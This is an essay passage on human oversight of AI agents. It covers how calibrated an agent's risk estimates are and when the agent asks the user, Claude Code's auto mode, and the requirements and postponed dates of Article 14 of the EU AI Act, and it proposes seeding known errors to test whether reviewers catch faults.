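An agent's risk estimates must distinguish risky actions from safe ones, as well as being calibrated. If 3% of an agent's actions are faulty and it gives every action a 3% chance of being faulty, it is perfectly calibrated, but it would ask about every action with the 2% threshold and about none with a 5% threshold. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which is consistent with useful estimates but doesn't establish that they are calibrated.

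Designers can also make an agent more or less likely to ask questions without changing the information it has. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but the user may have wanted some of the questions Claude doesn't ask.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applications, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt.

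A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The wording on over-reliance is about awareness, which the evidence suggests is a weak remedy. In the track experiment, some drivers crashed even after researchers had explained the car's limits to them. Awareness doesn't make a fault easier to see or give a busy person more time to look for it. A stop button helps only after someone has noticed the fault, and only if the process is slow enough to stop in time.

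The requirement that people can detect anomalies is closer to what matters, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share of them a person should catch. A provider could comply on paper with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, without finding out whether anyone detects faults. Seeding known errors would measure this. For example, a company that uses AI to screen applicants could take 50 invented applications that the system had wrongly rejected, add them to the pile a recruiter reviews, and count how many the recruiter reinstates.
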